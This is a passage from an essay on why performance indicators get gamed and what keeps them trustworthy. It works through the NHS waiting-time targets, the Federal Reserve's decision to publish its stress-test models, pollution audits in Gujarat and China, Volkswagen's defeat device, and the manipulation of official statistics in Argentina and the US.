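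Two comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved the lives. Patients with more dangerous conditions had larger cuts in waiting and larger falls in deaths, but no larger rise in admissions. On days when wards were crowded, the rule caused fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount. In their summary for VoxEU, an economics site, the researchers call this strong evidence but not proof of cause. A later study of more than 5 million patients in England, described in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*, is consistent with their findings. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, although long delays also happen when hospitals are under strain in other ways.

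### Keeping a target that people game

The four-hour rule led to unnecessary admissions and probably saved lives in the same departments during the same two years. Assuming that each person saved lived only one more year, Gruber and his colleagues estimated that the rule cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, close to the upper limit that British health authorities normally accept. The estimate covers only the effect of the deadline with staff and equipment held constant, so it leaves out whatever hospitals gained or lost by reorganising their emergency departments to meet the rule or moving staff from elsewhere.

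A target can do this much good despite gaming when the thing it counts is valuable in itself and the quickest way to raise the figure is often to do the work. Patients benefit from leaving an emergency department sooner, even if their doctors are thinking about the deadline. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research by his own university, similarly includes waiting times among the measures that can be backed by sanctions, and gives policing as an example of a service that gaming can make worse. The altered ambulance times suggest that somebody needs to check the recorded times even when the measure is a good one.

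Bevan and Hood did not want to abolish the targets, and thought nobody would wish to go back to the waits of the 1990s. They proposed making it less predictable how the government would assess trusts, so that managers couldn't prepare for a known week or a known number. They also wanted an independent body to check whether reported improvements were real and what harm they had done to work that is hard to measure. When they wrote in 2006, the government had just given the job of checking NHS data to a commission with no staff in the trusts.

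## Bank stress tests: deciding how much of the test to reveal

Bevan and Hood wanted the government to assess hospitals in ways that managers couldn't predict. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tested large banks partly on this principle for more than a decade. Every year it estimates how each bank would fare in an imaginary recession, and until October 2025 it kept the exact models secret. Under rules it adopted on 30 September 2026, it will publish the models every year and ask for comments on important changes. Supporters say banks and the public should be able to check a calculation that decides how much loss-absorbing money a bank needs. Opponents say banks will learn how to pass without becoming safer.

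### From an imaginary recession to a requirement

A bank's *capital* is roughly the money its shareholders have put in and left in the business. Losses use up capital before they reach depositors, so a bank with more capital can survive a worse recession. The Fed ran its first stress test in 2009, when investors had lost confidence in American banks. Michael Barr, who was at the Treasury then and is now a Fed governor, describes that test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) as an ad hoc measure to restore confidence.

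The test now generally covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets. A Fed staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, describes how it works:

1. The Fed invents a severe recession and describes it with 28 variables. In the version it proposed for 2026, unemployment rises from 4.5 to 10 per cent, share prices fall by more than half and house prices fall by 29 per cent. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to market prices.
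2. The Fed feeds this scenario, along with detailed data on each bank's loans and investments, into its own models. They estimate the bank's losses and revenue over nine quarters.
3. It divides the capital the bank would have left by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more, and finds the lowest point this ratio reaches.
4. The fall from the starting ratio to the lowest one, plus four quarters of planned dividends, becomes the bank's *stress capital buffer*. The buffer can't be less than 2.5 per cent, and the bank must hold it on top of a basic minimum of 4.5 per cent.

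Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, a ratio of 12 per cent. In the test scenario it loses $9 billion and earns $6 billion, so its ratio falls by 3 percentage points to 9 per cent. Adding $0.5 billion of planned dividends to that fall gives a buffer of 3.5 per cent. With the 4.5 per cent minimum, the total requirement is 8 per cent, before the surcharge that the very largest banks pay. If the models had projected another $1 billion of losses, the bank would have needed another $1 billion of capital, which shareholders generally prefer to receive as dividends.

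The Fed linked the test result to the buffer in 2020. Before then, it could stop a bank from paying dividends if the bank's projected ratio was too low. Using the result to calculate a binding requirement gave banks a stronger claim to see the models and a larger reward for gaming them.

### What a bank could do with the models

The Fed has long published the scenario and each bank's result. In 2019 it added some information about the models' structure and main variables, but not the full equations and coefficients, which a bank needs to work out how its result would change if it swapped one kind of loan for another.

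Suppose the bank in the example has $50 billion of property loans, half on warehouses and half on offices, and either kind would lose 8 per cent in the recession. The Fed's model predicts losses of 6 per cent for warehouses and 10 per cent for offices. The errors cancel out, so the projected loss of $4 billion is correct. If the bank sees the model, it can cut the projected loss to $3 billion by moving all of its property lending to warehouses. The buffer then falls by a percentage point, although the real loss would still be $4 billion and the bank has reported everything honestly. If other banks do the same, they will all be exposed to a slump in warehouses.

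Public comment can introduce its own bias. Banks would point out that 10 per cent is too high for offices, and the Fed would correct it to 8, but no bank has a reason to point out that 6 per cent is too low for warehouses. The model would then project a loss of $3.5 billion for a bank that still held half of each, which is too low even though the bank hasn't changed its lending. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, calls this a "one-way ratchet". Academics and other outsiders could object to the 6 per cent, as the Fed's staff hope they will, but they have less at stake than the banks.

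*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, analyses a regulator who must decide whether to reveal its model to a bank. A bank that knows the model games the test, but one that doesn't may avoid lending that would benefit society, for fear that the model will treat those loans harshly. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier to pass. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can still be best, for example when a shortage of capital would do little damage. Their result is theoretical, and nobody has measured how much sound lending American banks avoided because the models were secret.

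Aiken and colleagues concede that disclosure may lead banks to copy the Fed's models and may delay changes to those models while new risks build up. But they expect outside critics to improve the models, banks to plan their capital better, and investors to judge each bank's risks more accurately. They also expect more confidence that the test is fair. The fairness argument seems to me the hardest to rebut, because a bank cannot challenge an error in a calculation it isn't allowed to see.

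### Evidence from earlier tests

The closest precedent for a fully published test is the one that a federal agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, ran from 2002 for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. The law required the agency to disclose its model and scenarios in full. Both companies passed, but in September 2008 the government took control of them, and their rescue cost $187.5 billion.

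In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen studied the part of the model that predicted losses on ordinary 30-year mortgages. They found that the agency never updated the model's specification or parameters while the rule was in force, and that the scenario's fall in house prices was too mild. Each problem led the agency to underestimate losses badly. Because the model was part of a published regulation, changing it would generally have required another round of formal rule-making. The study is good evidence that a published model can become outdated, but it doesn't show that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac chose their mortgages to exploit the model.

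European supervisors had a different problem, as their tests passed banks that soon got into trouble. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and failed seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, and by November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A year later eight of 90 banks failed the test. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably, and in October 2011 governments had to break it up. The banks did the calculations themselves under common rules, with checks by supervisors. The scenarios also left out a default by a euro-area government, which investors feared most. Supervisors had a reason to leave it out, since publishing a scenario in which Greece defaulted would have alarmed the markets.

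In 2011, however, the European supervisors also published detailed figures on each bank's holdings of government bonds. Analysts could apply their own assumptions about Greece and see which banks would be in trouble. This kind of disclosure helps outsiders check the result without showing banks how to game the model.

Stress test results can be predictable even when the models are secret. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016), by Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, found that for banks in both the 2013 and 2014 tests, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Some of this is unsurprising, because a bank with a large loan book one year usually has a large one the next. A bank also can't work out which loans to swap just from knowing roughly what its total losses will be. But Glasserman and Tangirala concluded that the tests were probably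 becoming less informative, and suggested using more varied scenarios.

Banks' own risk models provide the best evidence of gaming. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined German banks after new rules let them use their own risk estimates to set capital requirements. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems. The banks' models underestimated how often the loans they covered would default, and the banks with the most to gain under-reported risk the most. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had told the regulator.

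The interest rate worked as a second measure. A bank loses money if it sets the rate too low, so it has a reason to set it accurately even when it has a reason to misstate the official number.

### The lawsuit and the Fed's change of course

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the test and make it more transparent. The next day several trade groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the Fed in federal court in Ohio. They argued that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, required the Fed to publish its models and scenarios for comment. According to Hintze (2026), the groups complained that opaque models made requirements volatile and sometimes unjust.

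The Fed at first defended its secrecy in court. Its lawyers wrote that full disclosure would let banks improve their results "without materially changing their risk profile", according to a letter from critics of the reform, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The Fed had made much the same argument in 2019. The critics blame the change of course on Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, but the Fed had announced its plan months before she took the post.

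In October 2025 the Fed published its stress test models in full and proposed changes to them. Bowman expected the reform to improve market discipline, fairness and the effectiveness of the test. Barr voted against it. In a speech the month before, he had compared full disclosure to handing out the test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. In his dissent he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, make their balance sheets look safer for the test, and buy temporary loss protection that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He argued that the annual round of comments would slow changes to the models, which would fall behind as banks invented new products. He added that the Fed acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate by how much.

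Barr wanted to lower the stakes instead by separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). The Bank Policy Institute replied that this would abandon the Fed's progress towards transparency and was inconsistent with the law, Banking Dive reported. Under Barr's plan, the Fed could have kept its models secret and flexible, but it would have needed another way to set the capital buffer.

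### The $115 billion

Barr's best-known figure concerns the changes to the models rather than their publication. He calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have left banks' projected capital ratios about one percentage point higher in the 2024 or 2025 test. That is about $115 billion of extra capital that the models project banks would still have after the recession. Required capital would fall by much less, because the Fed also changed its revenue model in the other direction. Aiken and colleagues give these averages for the two tests:

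| Models | Effect on the projected fall in the capital ratio (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fall under the existing models | 2.1 |
| Credit risk | −0.4 |
| Securities | +0.1 |
| Market risk | −0.2 |
| Operational risk | −0.5 |
| Revenue | +0.7 |
| Fall under the proposed models | 1.8 |

The three reductions that Barr counts add up to 1.1 points, but the revenue model offsets most of that total. The staff estimate that buffers would fall by 0.23 points on average, or about 2.2 per cent of required capital. This is less than the 0.3-point difference in the table, partly because some banks' buffers are already at the 2.5 per cent floor. Using Barr's conversion, 0.23 points is about $26 billion, while the Senate Banking Committee's letter puts the reduction at $35 billion.

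Barr doubts that the offset will last. The new revenue model relies on the banking industry's own estimates of its fees and expenses, so banks have a reason to make them more optimistic. The German evidence supports his concern, although no single bank could move an industry-wide estimate as easily as its own. If the revenue offset disappeared and nothing else changed, the projected fall would shrink by about 1 point instead of 0.3.

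A simpler model can also understate losses, as one of the credit changes shows. The Fed proposed to reduce regional variation in its projections for mortgages and other consumer loans. Mortgage losses rise steeply once house prices fall far enough for borrowers to owe more than their homes are worth. Suppose that losses are 1 per cent when prices fall by 10 per cent, 4 per cent when they fall by 30 per cent, and 13 per cent when they fall by 50 per cent. If prices fall by 10 per cent in half the country and 50 per cent in the other half, losses average 7 per cent. A model that uses only the national average fall of 30 per cent would predict 4 per cent. The staff justified the change by saying that regional differences and sudden jumps in projected losses could unduly affect where banks lend.

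### A year when the results didn't count

In February 2026 the Fed voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers through 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment (FindKnowDo, *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*). Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026). He saw the freeze as an early case of the stagnation he had predicted, because banks would hold capital against outdated results. He also objected to several model changes that made the 2026 test less severe.

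The Fed ran the test anyway, and all 32 banks passed (CFi.CN, *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*, 2026). Their combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform (Kyle Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, American Banker, 2026). The large banks then announced record payouts to shareholders, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on Wallstreetcn.

The small fall in capital could mean that the banks were stronger or that the test was easier. Barr had said in October that the proposed scenario was at the mild end compared with earlier years. The Fed could distinguish these explanations by running the 2026 balance sheets through the 2025 scenario and models. The result can't show whether banks were gaming the newly published models, because the Fed based the 2026 test on its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), which kept the methods published in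 June 2025.

### The rules of 30 September 2026

The Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one, as Kyle Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports. Barr was again the only dissenter. The rules are largely the same as the 2025 proposals, and TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, lists the main provisions:

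- The Fed will ask for public comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models.
- The rules set the models for the 2027 test, the way the Fed designs its scenarios, and a new calendar.
- Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and whichever causes the larger loss will count.
- From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two latest results.

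The Fed expects year-to-year changes in requirements to shrink by about half, with little effect on total requirements. Averaging two years of results could by itself explain the smaller changes. If a bank's results varied independently from year to year, averaging would halve the typical change in its buffer. But averaging also dampens real increases in risk, so a bank that became much riskier would see only half the increase in its requirement in the first year.

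Some provisions of the 2025 proposal would make the test harder to game. The test would use banks' balance sheets from 30 September, and the Fed would publish the draft scenario about two weeks later, too late for banks to adjust those balance sheets. For the market shock, the Fed could choose any date in the previous year, so a trading bank wouldn't know which day's positions would count. Using two shocks would also partly provide the varied scenarios that Glasserman and Tangirala wanted.

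Other provisions make the scenario easier to guess. For example, the proposal included a formula under which share prices fall by 50 per cent, plus half of any rise over the past year or minus half of any fall, with the adjustment limited to 10 points either way. After a year in which shares rose by 16 per cent, anyone can work out that the scenario will have them falling by 58 per cent. An advantage of the formula is that it makes the test harsher after a boom.

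The proposed guides for government bonds are more worrying, because under them, long-term interest rates always fall. Bonds gain value when rates fall, so a bank with many long-dated bonds looks safe then. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rates had risen and its bonds had lost value. Because of looser rules, the Fed hadn't yet tested the bank, but a scenario with falling rates would have missed the main danger anyway. The proposed 2026 market shock does include rising rates, but it applies only to banks with large trading businesses.

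The trade groups welcomed the rules and told the Ohio court on 3 December that they were dropping their suit, according to *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026). They also suggested improvements to the model for fees and other non-interest income, on which the Fed had asked for further comment when it adopted the rules. That model is part of the revenue model that offsets most of the reductions elsewhere, so changes to it could determine whether total requirements stay the same.

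### How to tell later who was right

Several results that people will probably cite can't settle the dispute. Every bank may pass, but every bank also passed in 2026 under the older methods. Averaging will almost certainly make requirements less volatile. Banks may also hold a thinner cushion above their requirements. Barr predicts this and considers it dangerous, but supporters of the reform could see it as the better planning they promised.

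A more useful check is to keep running the old models. In December 2025, the Fed published the overall results of the 2025 test under both the old and the proposed models, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025). If it did this every year, the old models would serve as a second measure, like the discontinued test that Koretz and colleagues gave in 1990, because banks gain nothing by doing well on models that no longer count. The difference between the two sets of models started at about 0.3 points on average. If it grows while the scenario stays similar, banks are probably shifting towards whatever the new models treat mildly. The comparison should start from the 2025 test because banks have been able to study the new models since October 2025.

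Researchers could also look at which loans grow fastest. If they are loans with high interest rates and low projected losses, Barr's prediction is coming true, because banks are charging for a risk that the Fed's models miss. If growth is unrelated to the gap between interest rates and projected losses, Bowman's side has the better case.

The leverage ratio compares the same banks' capital with their total assets, regardless of how risky those assets are judged to be. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr described it as a way to prevent the gaming of risk-based requirements. He said that the largest banks had already been lowering their risk-weighted assets relative to their total assets, so a continued decline at the old pace would prove little about the new rules. Analysts can look for signs that banks rearranged their balance sheets for 30 September by comparing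 that day's figures with averages for the whole quarter.

Under the 2025 proposal, the Fed would have to seek public comment on any model change that could move a bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1. To check whether comments push the models in one direction, anyone could count how many of these changes raise projected losses and how many lower them, and track how long the Fed takes to add a new risk. A long run of changes that lower projected losses would support Barr's argument, unless the old models really had overstated losses.

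Only a recession can test whether publishing the models does harm. Afterwards, the Fed could put the actual path of unemployment, house prices and interest rates into the published models and compare the projected losses with the real ones. If the projections are close, and no worse for the kinds of lending that grew fastest after publication, then publication did little harm. If losses are much higher than projected in exactly those kinds of lending, banks will have found the weak points in the models before the Fed did.

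## What robust indicators had in common

Some indicators have stayed believable even though much depended on them. They tend to share a few protections, but each protection has also failed somewhere when little else supported it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from pollution control, because an inspector can measure the same chimney twice.

### A measurer who does not depend on the measured

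In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times, samples the air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual system, the factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that submitted nothing could lose its water and electricity. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

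Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and chose about half at random. For those plants, in 2009 and 2010, they changed the audit in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't refuse.
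- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned to measure a random fifth of the readings again, without warning and typically ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and that 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59 per cent were over the limit and 19 per cent were in that range.

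This bunching can have innocent causes. Managers may clean up just enough to pass, or the regulator may have set the limit at a level that plants can barely meet. In either case the true readings would also have bunched below the limit, but they didn't.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limit than the colleges found. The new arrangement cut that gap to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued, and dust readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

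About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Duflo and her colleagues tentatively estimated the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them worked. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor of those plants became eligible for it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Two years may also be too short for ways round the system to appear, such as collusion between the colleges and the auditors.

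In China, city leaders' chances of promotion depend partly on air quality. In 2016 the environment ministry took about 1,500 air monitoring stations away from city governments and hired six companies to run them. The ministry chose and paid the companies, and cities could not dismiss them. It also spread each company's stations across several provinces to discourage close ties with local officials.

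A city could still offer the operator other work, because cities also buy equipment and services for their own monitoring stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform cities began to favour the company that ran their national stations. Among cities and companies that did any business with each other between 2015 and 2018, the chance of a contract in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points, from 12.5 per cent. After a city signed its first such contract, its national stations reported 3 to 5 per cent less pollution, while satellite estimates for the same places didn't change. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities where the party secretary, the most senior official, was still young enough for promotion.

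The evidence for collusion is indirect. Yang (2026), discussing the paper at a conference, pointed out that the satellite estimates average over about 10 kilometres. If a city moved a dirty workshop from 2 kilometres to 7 kilometres from a station, the station's reading would fall without any tampering and the satellite would show no change. A city may also hire the company it already deals with because that is convenient. The local contracts were also small, so an operator that colluded would be risking a valuable national contract for a minor one. In favour of collusion, the readings showed no drift before the contracts and fell soon after them, and cities with no promotion at stake did not change their buying in the same way.

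Yang also argues in the reform's favour that a local bureau could previously tamper with its own station without giving anything up, whereas afterwards it had to give away a contract. The obvious fix is to bar operators from all other work for the cities they measure. Fisman and colleagues don't know why the ministry didn't do this, but suggest that companies might then have refused to bid.

### An instrument that is hard to tamper with

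For years China judged cities by their number of "Blue Sky Days", days when a pollution index stayed below a threshold. According to *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, Beijing's official figures from 2008 onwards contained suspiciously few days just over the threshold and too many just under it. Readings from the US Embassy's own monitor in Beijing showed no such pattern.

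The government then built automatic stations that sent their readings directly to the national network. Cities switched over on different days, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used these switches to measure the earlier dishonesty. The air doesn't suddenly become dirtier on the day a machine takes over, so any jump in the figures that day must come from the change in measurement. Across 654 such comparisons, reported concentrations of PM10, a type of fine dust, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about a quarter too low. People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, so the false figures had probably led some of them to go without protection.

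Automation made it harder to invent readings, but people could still alter the air that reached the sensors. Officials in some cities sprayed water near them, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton into the inlets, removing it when the readings became implausibly low. Yang describes a case in Linfen, in Shanxi province, where people blocked inlets, blew air at them with electric fans and switched equipment off at night, lowering the readings by 30 to 50 per cent. Police detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the company hired to run the stations.

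Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared official hourly readings with those of US diplomatic missions in five Chinese cities between January 2015 and June 2017, when the official stations were already automatic. The readings diverged more often than chance would explain. In four of the cities, the pattern suggested that local governments under-reported pollution, particularly on heavily polluted days. Automation had still removed a large and routine distortion, and the tampering that remained took effort, left physical traces and could send people to prison.

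### A test that the measured party cannot recognise

A tamper-proof instrument can still give a false result if the thing being measured behaves differently during the test. Regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, using a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew. For several years, Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the running time of the engine. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The US authorities call such software a *defeat device*.

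The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, uncovered the problem while trying to show that diesels could be clean. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of a BMW and two Volkswagens on American roads with portable equipment. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the portable equipment and the driving conditions were unlikely to be to blame.

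The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but regulators in California tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted using the defeat device in September 2015, after US authorities withheld approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the device.

The engineers caught Volkswagen's cheating because they measured the same gas as the official test but tested the cars differently. More frequent inspections of the official kind would not have caught it. Even a regulator with its own laboratory, honest staff and perfect instruments would have passed every car if it used the standard routine.

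In 2017 the European Union began requiring a road test for new car models as well as the laboratory test. A driver takes the car on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes with measuring equipment attached. Roadside sensors have since recorded much lower emissions from diesels approved under these rules, although the engines also improved for other reasons. The test is still partly predictable because the rules set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, so manufacturers can concentrate on conditions inside those ranges. At first the rules also allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

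People can also exploit the time and place of a measurement. In the United States, local agencies run the air monitors that decide whether their area meets federal standards. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors took fewer samples on days when the authorities had warned of bad air. One in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33 per cent fewer. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Breakdowns and other innocent causes of missing readings shouldn't coincide with pollution alerts so regularly.

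From 2003, China's central government used water pollution readings from several hundred river stations to help decide officials' promotions. A station can only detect pollution that flows down to it. According to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, this gave officials a reason to regulate factories just upstream of a station strictly and neglect those downstream. The readings were accurate, but they didn't include the pollution that remained below the station.

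The Gujarat trial also had this kind of gap. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters just for that day. The colleges' surprise visits covered only a fifth of readings, but managers couldn't know which ones.

### A statistical office that its government cannot bend

Independence is hardest to arrange when the government is being measured, because it pays for the official statistics by which voters and lenders judge it. The consumer price index shows how a statistics office can stay honest and how quickly it can become dishonest. Collectors record the prices of thousands of goods and services in shops or online, and the office averages them, weighting each by how much households spend on it. Governments usually want the result to be low.

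Argentina's consumer price index had a good reputation until January 2007, when Néstor Kirchner's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran it at the national statistics institute, INDEC. By her account, the official in charge of price controls had demanded the names of the shops in the sample, which the law kept confidential. With the list he could have pressed those shops to hold down their prices, and the index would have understated inflation even though the collectors recorded prices accurately.

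In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo compared official inflation with prices he collected every day from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries. His figures roughly matched official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, between 2007 and 2011, online prices rose by about 20 per cent a year, while the official index rose by about 8 per cent. Because the method worked in the other four countries, the gap in Argentina is unlikely to come from a quirk of supermarket websites.

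Argentina's government had linked some of its bonds to the official inflation index, so understating inflation reduced what it owed bondholders. Over four years, a 100-peso bond linked to the index would grow to 207 pesos at 20 per cent inflation, but to only 136 at the official rate of 8 per cent, about a third less. In 2011 the government fined private economists who published higher estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then announced the average of those estimates every month. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013, but the official index didn't recover until a new government took office in December 2015, suspended it and rebuilt it the following year.

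The United States has more layers of protection, but one of them failed in August 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes both the price index and the monthly count of jobs. On 1 August it reported only 73,000 new jobs for July and reduced its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures rigged, without offering evidence. The bureau regularly revises its estimates because some employers answer late, and once a year it corrects the count against tax records that cover nearly every job.

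The law gives the commissioner a four-year term but lets the president end it early, so it was weak protection. Other safeguards lasted longer. Career staff compile the figures, and former commissioners appointed by presidents of both parties said the commissioner doesn't see the figures until they are final. In September, under an acting commissioner, the bureau reported 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a loss of 13,000. The White House withdrew its nomination of the economist E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer.

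The bureau's staff kept publishing bad news for at least a month after the dismissal. Slower damage is harder to rule out, because an official who has seen a colleague lose her job may hesitate to adopt a method that would make the figures look worse. A lack of resources can also make an index less accurate without anyone falsifying it. In 2025 the bureau stopped collecting prices in a few cities for this reason and estimated more of the missing prices.

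### Five more protections and where they ran out

**A second measure without stakes.** Most of the distortions described so far came to light through a second measure, such as the US Embassy's monitor, the supermarket websites, the national school test NAEP or surveys of crime victims. Such a measure can be too noisy to judge a single state or city. It can also draw objections once it embarrasses somebody, and because nothing depends on it, few people defend it when money is short. Dialogue Earth's *The diplomacy of air pollution* reports that in 2012 a Chinese vice minister said that embassies publishing air readings broke diplomatic conventions and Chinese law. The embassy kept publishing, and the readings remained useful for more than a decade. In March 2025 the US State Department stopped sharing air data from its embassies, citing its budget.

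Robust indicators had raw records that outsiders could use to check the figures afterwards, such as the call logs of the English police and the answer sheets of Chicago's schools. Such records help only if they begin before anyone can leave something out and if somebody examines them. Washington's police had an edit log, but nobody examined it.

**New questions.** In Texarkana, people passed on the answers to a test. New questions prevent this, but the 1991 study of an urban school district suggests that teachers can still prepare pupils for a familiar format, so the content and format have to change too. Financial regulators also need to renew their tests, which the agency overseeing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed to do. Keeping parts of a test secret, as the Federal Reserve did with its models, is a partial substitute for renewing it.

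**Graded consequences.** When a penalty grows with the size of the problem, nobody gains much by moving from just over a line to just under it. Gujarat's pollution regulator roughly followed this pattern, threatening to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over 10 times. After auditors began reporting more honestly, the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, so plants slightly over it seem to have had little reason to act.

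Graded penalties didn't make auditors honest in the old reports, however. The same regulator was applying the same penalties when auditors reported most plants as just under the limit.

**Separate penalties for faking.** If an honest bad result and a discovered fake cost the same, faking is the better bet. Suppose that a bad result costs a plant L. A fake avoids that cost unless an inspector finds it, which happens with probability p, and then the plant pays L plus an extra penalty F. Honesty is cheaper when

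L < p × (L + F), or F > L × (1 − p)/p

If the chance of discovery is one in five, the extra penalty has to be more than four times the loss from the bad result. If the chance is one in twenty, it has to be more than 19 times that loss. Doubling the stakes doubles the penalty needed, so anyone who raises the stakes of an indicator has to put more into protecting it.

Gujarat's rules threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence, but without repeat measurements the chance of catching them was close to zero, so the threat did little. Large fines in the United States also fail to deter a company that expects to escape discovery. In 1998 seven makers of lorry engines settled a case over software that cut pollution controls at motorway speeds, with civil fines of $83 million. Volkswagen still installed its own software about a decade later, and eventually paid a criminal fine of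 $2.8 billion in the United States, where two of its employees went to prison. In China, the court imposed prison sentences for the Linfen tampering under a separate law against sabotaging computer systems, so it punished the interference and not the city's dirty air.

### The indicators side by side

The table compares the main cases. Its last column gives the best available judgement of whether people could believe the number.

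| Indicator | What depended on it | Main protections | Main weakness | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAEP, the US national school test | Little for any school | Outside staff, wide range of questions | Small samples | Yes, with a lot of noise |
| Texas state test, 1990s | Graduation, staff evaluations | New questions each year | Familiar format, pupils' own teachers gave it | No, much of the gain did not appear on NAEP |
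| Recorded crime, England and Wales | Police targets and careers | Call logs, victim survey | Police decided what to record, and regular outside audits ended in 2007 | No, about a fifth was missing |
| Homicide counts | Police careers and political standing | A body, and a doctor outside the police | Too few cases to confirm other crime figures | Yes |
| Ambulance response times, England | Star ratings, executives' jobs | Times recorded to the minute | Ambulance services timed themselves | No, inspectors found "corrected" times in a third of services |
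| Gujarat audits, old system | Closure, loss of power | Licensed auditors, penalties on paper | Plants chose and paid the auditor | No |
| Gujarat audits in the trial | The same | Random assignment, central pay, surprise re-measurement | Plants knew when auditors would visit | Mostly |
| Chinese air readings after 2016 | Officials' promotion | Automatic stations, operators hired centrally | Operators could win local contracts | Partly |
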